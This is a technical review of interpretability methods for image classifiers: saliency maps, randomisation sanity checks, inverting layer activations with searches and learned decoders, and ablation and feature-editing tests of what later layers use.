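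With trained weights, the image is only partly recovered. In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced even the fine detail of the photograph, but in the trained network it kept the main object and lost much of the background. To find which layers caused the loss, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later ones random. More of the background disappeared with each trained convolutional layer, but training the final fully connected layers, which produce the class scores, made almost no difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". The plain gradient changed considerably, while the pictures from the other two methods hardly changed.

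Zheng and colleagues extended the theory to several other backward methods, which they say align with the input "by combining the weights of activated neurons". They show that the weights need not be Gaussian, as long as they favour no direction over any other. They too found that the pictures from an untrained VGG-16 resembled the photographs more than those from the trained one. In the trained network, colour disappeared in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. (Depth and architecture can also destroy the resemblance altogether, as Shu's near-zero cosine for ResNet18 shows.)

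### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison with an untrained network into a general test. Saliency maps are meant to show which pixels matter to a network's answer. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and measured how much each map changed. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so if its map looks the same as one from a network trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

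The plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised, and after training on shuffled labels it still highlighted most of each digit. With methods that multiply the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the outline came from the image itself, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

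One of their examples is an exact active-weight sum. It is the gradient of the total activation in a network that applies a single random 3 by 3 filter at every position, followed by a ReLU. The result looks like the output of an edge detector. Where brightness is even, the filter fires at every position or at none, so the sum is constant. It changes only where the pattern of active units changes, near edges. An untrained layer can therefore turn a photograph into a neat line drawing that a viewer might take as evidence that the network understands shape.

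*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. The finding for later layers held up, and the paper reported the same failure in several other methods. In PatternNet, the method of Kindermans and colleagues that replaces weights with patterns, two random signals sent back from the top of the network ended up pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.99. PatternNet's pictures may show what is in the image, but they contain very little information about what the later layers do with it.

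Other replies concern the test itself. *Sanity Checks* compares maps on ordinary datasets, where the object that determines the label is often the only thing worth drawing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise passes easily, because it changes every time. They add that if the lower layers discard part of an image, that part still has no effect after the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They conclude that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods.

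The usual position in 2026, taken in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that an explanation must pass these tests, but passing them does not guarantee that it is useful. Comparisons with random networks have also spread beyond saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with random weights. In many settings, the features roughly matched those from trained models, both in interpretability scores and in how well they reconstructed the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It argues that researchers should routinely run their whole analysis on a randomised network and report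 how far the trained network's results differ.

### A control for the sums

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the exact sums in an ordinary classifier, but running one on a first layer would take little compute.

1. Train the network from several random starts, and keep a copy of each set of starting weights as an untrained layer. Adjust the biases of the untrained layers so that their units fire about as often as the trained ones.
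2. Train more copies on the same images with shuffled labels, until they fit their labels about as well as the ordinary networks fit theirs.
3. Compute the same sum for the same new images in every layer, and display all the results by the same rule.
4. Measure the cosine of each sum with its own input and with other images. Then subtract the multiple of the input that fits the sum best, and average what is left over the layers of each kind.

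Training teaches a network where digits tend to lie even when the labels are shuffled, so the comparison includes shuffled-label networks. A difference between them and the untrained layers shows an effect of training on these images, and a difference between them and the ordinary networks shows an effect of the correct labels. Either difference has to be larger than the variation between networks of the same kind, or noise alone could explain it, as in the case Binder and colleagues describe. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists correlation and a standard index of structural similarity among the possible measures of the size of a difference.

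A higher cosine after training would be weak evidence that units had learned strokes. If 500 units have random weights inside a 20 by 20 box around the digit and zeros elsewhere, the active-weight sum has a cosine of 0.53 instead of 0.41 because there is less speckle. Random weights can also produce a blurred copy of the image if neighbouring weights tend to agree, because the signed sum is then on average the image multiplied by the weights' covariance matrix. A stricter control would use random weights with the same averages and covariances as the trained ones. Any difference between the trained layer and this control would depend on more specific arrangements of weights.

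Departures from the input are better evidence because random weights can't produce them consistently. If the weights favour no direction, the sum is equally likely to deviate from the image in any direction, so its average over many layers lies along the image. Each untrained layer adds its own speckle, but the speckle averages out. A deviation that recurs across trained layers but not untrained ones therefore comes from training. If the architecture causes the deviation, as with the outlines drawn by a single random filter or the flattened brightness of wall and sky, untrained layers will show it too.

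By this standard, the most informative picture in Hinton's demonstration is the reconstruction of a 3 that looks like a 2. The 2s were reconstructed intact, but a large enough layer of random weights would also have reconstructed a 2 as a speckled 2, and it would have reconstructed the 3 as a speckled 3.

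## What a layer contains, responds to and passes on

When people say a layer perceives an image, they may mean that someone could recover the image from the layer's activations, that the layer's units respond to what is in the image, or that later layers use this information to produce the answer. One of these can be true when the others are false.

### Six images, a T and a stem

The T without its top-right pixel gives the small T layer activations of 0.5 for the top row and 1.5 for the middle column. Anyone who knows the weights and biases, and knows that every pixel is black or white, can recover much of the image from these numbers. The 1.5 means all three pixels in the middle column have ink. The 0.5 means two of the three in the top row do, and since the top-centre pixel is one of them, exactly one top corner has ink. The bottom-row unit is silent although its middle pixel has ink,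 so both bottom corners are blank. Six of the 512 possible images fit these activations.

The active-weight sum for the same image is a whole T with both corners, because the top-row unit responds to ink in either corner. Now suppose the network only has to detect whether the letter has a stem, and its output unit has a weight of 1 on the middle-column unit and 0 on the other three. The activations still contain the information that one corner is missing, and the units still respond to a full bar, but neither affects the output.

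Of the three, a sum of weights addresses only the response, because it is a gradient of the layer's activation.

### Searching for a matching image

The most direct way to find out what a layer contains is to look for an image that produces the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and change it in small steps to reduce

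|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + λR(x)

Here Φ(x) is the list of activations for the candidate image x, and Φ₀ is the list to match. R(x) is an image prior, a penalty on images that don't look like photographs, and λ sets its strength. This prior keeps pixel values within a normal range and discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels.

One can solve a version of this problem by hand for the small T layer. If pixels can take any value and the prior favors the image of smallest length, the match for the damaged T is (0.375, 1.25, 0.375; 0, 0.875, 0; 0, 0.875, 0). This is the least-squares correction of the active-weight sum, and unlike the uncorrected sum it gives back the activations 0.5 and 1.5. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the shortest match is (0.5, 1, 0.5; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0). Neither match is the original image, but all three images produce the same activations, so the activations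 aren't enough to determine which the layer received.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied their search to every stage of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The convolutional layers gave recognisable photographs that became fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers gave images with similar parts in different places, such as several flamingos where the original had one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error in the activations as a share of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. The error was nearly equal for the first layer (10.0%) and the last (8.5%), although the first layer's result is almost a copy of the photograph and the last layer's is only a sketch of its parts. A low error means that two images give similar activations, but in a deep layer such images can still look quite different. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior considerably,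 the activations still matched very closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural. So much of what makes these pictures look like photographs comes from the prior.

### When a layer determines its input

For a single ReLU layer, one can say exactly when only one image matches. Each firing unit supplies an equation, wₖ·x = hₖ − bₖ. Each silent unit supplies only a limit, wₖ·x ≤ −bₖ. An image with n pixels has n unknowns, so the firing units fix it if their weights span all n pixel directions, meaning that every possible change to the image would alter at least one of their dot products. The image is then

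x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(h − b)

where the rows of W are the firing units' weights, and h and b list their activations and biases. Wᵀ(h − b) is a sum of those units' pictures, each multiplied by its dot product with the image, and the inverse corrects for overlap.

The limits set by silent units rarely narrow the possibilities to one image. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, show that this would require more boundaries than there are pixels to meet at a single point, which they consider very unlikely in practice. They trained a network on MNIST with 3,500 units in its first hidden layer, enough for roughly 784 to fire. When a test digit activated 784 units or more, they assumed that its activations determined the image. When it activated fewer than 723, the set of matching images was always infinitely large if pixels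 could take any value. For counts in between, some sets were infinitely large and others were finite.

In a smaller network, the first layer had 100 units, which supply at most 100 equations for 784 pixels. Behrmann and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 into one image that looks like a 6 and another that looks like a 4, and all three gave identical activations in the first layer. Every later layer therefore also has identical activations for them, so no decoder could tell from the activations alone which of the three the network had received.

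A layer that determines every possible input must meet the stricter condition that the weights of the firing units span the pixel directions for every input. This is a theorem of Puthawala and colleagues, given in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025). Without biases, no unit fires for both an image and its negative, so a layer for MNIST-sized images would need at least 2 × 784, or 1,568, units. Real images have no negative pixel values, and *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) derives the conditions for inputs in a limited range and for layers with biases and gives formulas for exact recovery.

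All of this assumes the graded code. The binary code gives only inequalities, not equations, so it can only narrow the image down to a region. Even when the graded code gives a unique solution, Behrmann and colleagues point out that small errors in the activations can become large errors in the image if the firing units' weight vectors are nearly parallel.

### Learned decoders

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder, a second network trained to turn activations back into photographs. They trained it to minimize squared pixel error, so the best possible decoder returns the average of all natural images with the given activations. This average is blurred only where those images differ.

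For the damaged T, the average of the six matching images is (0.33, 1, 0.67; 0.33, 1, 0.5; 0, 1, 0). If the decoder had been trained only on Ts with one top corner missing, left or right equally often, the same activations would instead give (0.5, 1, 0.5; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0), with nothing beside the stem below the top row. The layer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the decoder learned about images.

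Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered blurred images from AlexNet's later layers, with the right colours and roughly the right positions, even when the decoder received only the class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost both colour and position at that depth. The two results are probably compatible, because the search can return any image that has the right activations and that its weak prior allows, while the decoder averages over photographs. The activations could leave an object's position ambiguous among all possible images but predictable among photographs.

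A reconstruction can be blurred because the classifier discarded detail or because the decoder is poor. To distinguish these causes, Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, trained two decoders of the same design. One reconstructs the image from a layer of an already trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The other is part of an autoencoder with the same architecture as the classifier and decoder combined, but whose encoder and decoder are both trained to reconstruct the image. They attribute the loss of a texture to the classifier if it is missing only from the classifier's reconstruction, whereas the architecture or the decoder may be to blame if it is missing from both.

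In a simplified version of their linear example, an input has two independent values with variances of 9 and 1, and the layer has a single unit. The autoencoder keeps the value that varies more, so its average squared error is 1. A classifier whose label depends only on the other value keeps that one. Its error is 9, but it preserves more of what matters for its task. Given the input (6, 1), the autoencoder returns (6, 0) and the classifier's decoder returns (0, 1).

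Schneider and Vlachos tested this by training new classifiers on the reconstructions alone. The table gives some of their results for a VGG-type network.

| Images and layer | Error, classifier's layer | Error, autoencoder | New classifier's accuracy, from classifier's layer | New classifier's accuracy, from autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fifth from last | 0.029 | 0.002 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
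| MNIST, last | 0.374 | 0.028 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, fifth from last | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100, last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |

For MNIST, the last layer of both the classifier and the autoencoder has only ten numbers. The autoencoder still redraws digits well from its ten, so the classifier's much larger error comes from what it was trained to do, not from the small size of the layer. The accuracy results mostly fit the prediction, except in the last layer for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. In one example, the network mislabelled a 9 as a 7, and in reconstructions from successive layers the loop of the 9 gradually opens until the digit is a 7.

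The autoencoder's layers learned to produce activations that its decoder could use, but the classifier's layers did not. Some of the difference between the two may therefore be detail that the classifier's layer contains in a form this decoder can't use.

Successful recovery also doesn't show that a layer has learned anything. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder could recover from its output, one small patch at a time. In seven of nine ImageNet classifiers, among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. They then put random weights in one layer at a time, in these nine networks and four others trained on smaller photographs. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained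 weights allowed less recovery than random ones. On average, recovery with trained weights ranged from 10 percentage points lower in AlexNet to 4 points higher in one version of ResNet18, and in several networks the difference was negligible. Making the random units fire as often as the trained ones lowered recovery in all 13 networks, presumably because a unit that fires less often supplies fewer equations.

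### Recovery as a definition

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines what a set of activations represents as whatever a chosen readout method recovers from it, regardless of which image caused the activations. Many different sets of activations can therefore represent the same image.

Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activations for 64 ImageNet photographs and searched for images that matched the noisy activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, a relative of VGG-16, the images they found still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the photographs when noise had reduced the activations' correlation with the originals to 0.3. They attribute this to redundancy. A layer has far more activations than it needs to specify a natural image, so most random disturbances don't shift the activations towards those of a different image.

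Their search used a Deep Image Prior, an untrained network that generates the candidate image and favours natural-looking pictures. The prior could have removed the noise by itself, so they also tested it without VGG19 by adding noise directly to pixels. Recovery then tolerated much less noise. VGG19 without the prior also gave results similar to those with it, so the prior can't account for the whole effect. For images of pure noise, recovery tolerated no disturbance in any layer, which they connect with how well VGG19 has learned to handle such images. This result is harder to interpret, because a prior that favours natural pictures would also make noise hard to recover.

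The definition requires a readout to get at least two different images right. The active-weight sum, capped at 1, qualifies because it reconstructs a T as a T and a blank page as a blank page. The activations for the damaged T then "represent" a whole T, which Onoo and colleagues would call a misrepresentation, as when someone mistakes a rope for a snake. It is then literally true that the layer perceives a T, but only relative to a readout that a person chose and that isn't part of the network.

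### Detail supplied by the decoder

A strong decoder can add details that the layer did not contain. The clearest case comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who computed several kinds of hand-designed features from greyscale copies of photographs and trained decoders to redraw the originals in colour. The features contained no colour information, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, though they left some people grey and sometimes chose the wrong colour. The green of the grass is a good guess based on other photographs, but a viewer cannot tell that from the picture alone.

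Current decoders make much more convincing guesses. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, November 2026) recovers photographs from the activations of five modern vision networks: ConvNeXt, Swin, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and PE. One network uses the activations to predict the average of the matching images and how they vary around it, in the compressed form that an image generator uses. The method draws a random starting point from this range. A second network then moves that point step by step towards a realistic image, using the activations at every step. This technique is called flow matching. The second network starts out as Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on a vast number of pictures. Perera and colleagues trained the system on 68,410 photographs and tested it on 4,474 others.

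Across the five networks, CLIP assigned the recovered image to the same class as the original in 79% to 81% of cases. Pixel accuracy was more modest, at 20.2 to 21.8 decibels on a logarithmic scale called PSNR, where higher is better. FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real photographs, was between 3.9 and 5.0, where lower is better.

Taking more steps made the reconstructions more realistic but less accurate pixel by pixel. On ConvNeXt, a single step, which roughly returns the average of the matching images, gave a pixel accuracy of 21.87 decibels and an FID of 50.75. With 20 steps, the FID improved to 4.19, but pixel accuracy fell to 20.78 decibels, which means roughly 30% more squared error. The generated detail also brought the images' activations closer to the target, halving the distance from 0.105 to 0.052, since the blurred average of many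 matching images need not itself match.

Realism is therefore a poor measure of what a layer contains. When Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily, pixel accuracy dropped by 4 decibels, which means the squared error grew to about two and a half times its previous value. The FID was still 10.28, much better than the 63.58 that another method scored with the intact activations. Perera and colleagues say that the activations don't determine such detail and that a decoder has to generate it. Each random draw gives a different image for the same activations, so anything that changes between draws comes from the generator. Details that stay the same may also come from the generator, which could make every lawn green in every draw.

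Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have had the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) finds that two popular methods produce plausible pictures that don't accurately reflect what the person saw. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result has produced convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data. It recommends running the decoder on a signal with no information, and also on the true features of a known image to see whether it reproduces that image. Both checks would work equally well for image classifiers.

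### What later layers use

Even when a decoder recovers a detail without guessing, the network may not use that detail. For example, if the last hidden layer has 100 units and the network has ten labels, each label's score is a weighted sum of the same 100 activations. The activations can then change in at least 90 independent directions without changing any of the scores. A decoder reads all 100 activations and can draw whatever varies along those directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing.

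Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the difference in a vision transformer they trained to count black shapes, from one to ten. As in Shu's ViT-B/32, the answer comes from a summary list kept separate from the patches. In the final layers, a linear readout of a single patch containing an object gave the correct total count more than 90% of the time. But when Huang and Chang replaced that patch's activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer didn't change. In the middle layers, the readout was much less accurate, yet replacing one object's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2 even though the image still contained only one object. Huang and Chang suggest that the network copies information from the patches into the summary list in the middle layers and has finished by the end. Shu's drawings of patches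 that no longer affected the answer show the same result visually.

Ablating a unit, which means setting its activation to zero, directly tests whether later units use it. With the intact T as input, the T unit described earlier has a total of 3. Setting the top-row unit's activation to zero lowers this total to 1.5, so the T unit depends on it. Setting the left-column unit's activation to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero. Raising it to 1 lowers the total to 2, so the T unit also depends on the left-column unit being inactive. Editing an activation can therefore reveal a dependence that an ablation misses.

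Backup units can also hide a dependence. If the network answers "T" whenever the total exceeds 1, removing either the top-row unit or the middle-column unit leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares ablations with a readout that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. Removing features that both the readout and the model's output depended on changed the output substantially more than removing the same number of random features or features that only the readout relied on. So even when a readout predicts behaviour well, its weights don't identify which features the model uses.

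Even a successful ablation does not quite establish premise 4, that the rest of the network uses what the picture shows. It shows that later layers use a unit's activation, which is a single number. The unit's picture may contain things that don't affect that number for real images, such as speckle in a corner that is always blank in those images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) draws an image for each typical combination of activations and separately estimates which labels that combination supports. Some of its pictures show only water, but it estimates that those combinations support labels for various sea animals, which the pictures alone would not reveal.

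A label's effective weights do take use into account, but they explain one label's score and no longer show the layer as a whole.

### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) combines an edit with a reconstruction. It studies features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, so its evidence concerns learned directions rather than single units. Visual properties often occur together in photographs, so a feature that is active on pale tail feathers might respond to the colour, the tail's pose or birds in flight.

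To separate these possibilities, they change only the feature in question. If h is a patch's list of activations, z the feature's strength and w its direction in the decoder, the edited list is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The edited activations then go through the network's final layer, and a pretrained decoder turns the result into an image. Strengthening the tail feature made the feathers whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose.

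Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help predict a feature's behaviour. They chose 1,000 features and, for each, five pairs of similar images that differed strongly in how much they activated it. They had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which image in each pair activated the feature more, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They gave it examples of images with high and low activation, either alone or with the edited reconstructions.

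| Images | DINOv3, examples only | DINOv3, with reconstructions | SigLIP 2, examples only | SigLIP 2, with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | 73.0% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | 70.3% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars | 73.2% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.9% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

The reconstructions helped in seven of the eight settings. The gains were small, at most 1.8 points, but fairly consistent for birds and cars. Adding examples of low activation to examples of high activation helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and requires no decoder.

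To test the method, Gu and colleagues fed each edited reconstruction back into the network and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. Features of single patches did so in 64.4% of cases, not very far above the 50% expected by chance. Features of the summary list, which they changed by editing a combination of patch features, did so in 87.0%. The decoder evidently fails to show many of the patch edits faithfully, so a single redrawn image is weak evidence about what a feature means.

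The experiments on the summary list come closest to testing premise 4. Editing patch features changed features in the list nearer the network's output, which shows that the network passes on at least some of what those patch features represent. Gu and colleagues did not measure whether the edits changed a classifier's answer.

### The case for the simple sum

The simple sum has an advantage over all these methods because it needs no training, search or prior, only the layer's weights and the list of units that fire. A search needs an image prior, while a learned decoder needs thousands of photographs, and the best decoders start from a generator trained on far more. The input affects the sum only by determining which units fire, so any unexpected stroke in the result must be in the weights of at least one of those units, and anyone can look up which.

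Reconstructing an image from the network's own weights involves no outside decoder, which matters to someone who wants to study the network rather than get a good picture. When Hinton's network for 2s redraws a 3 as something like a 2, the error is informative because it comes from the network itself. But the weights also act as a kind of prior. They fill in the damaged T's missing corner much as a decoder colours in grass, so the reconstruction is no more reliable than a decoder's as a record of what was on the page.

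The reply still holds despite the objection about overlap. The least-squares coefficients depend only on weights, biases and activations, so the corrected sum needs no outside information except a preference for the shortest matching image. Replacing weights with patterns gives up part of this advantage, because patterns require the covariances of a collection of images. Without that replacement, however, the picture may include weights that only cancel noise.

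A bigger difficulty is that the exception covers so much. Because the input determines which units are used, even random weights can produce a recognisable digit. In Shu's swap of two photographs, nearly everything recognisable came from this choice of units. A picture made entirely of the network's weights can therefore still provide information mainly about the input.

On use, the reply has nothing to offer, because the sum is the same whatever the later layers do with the units.
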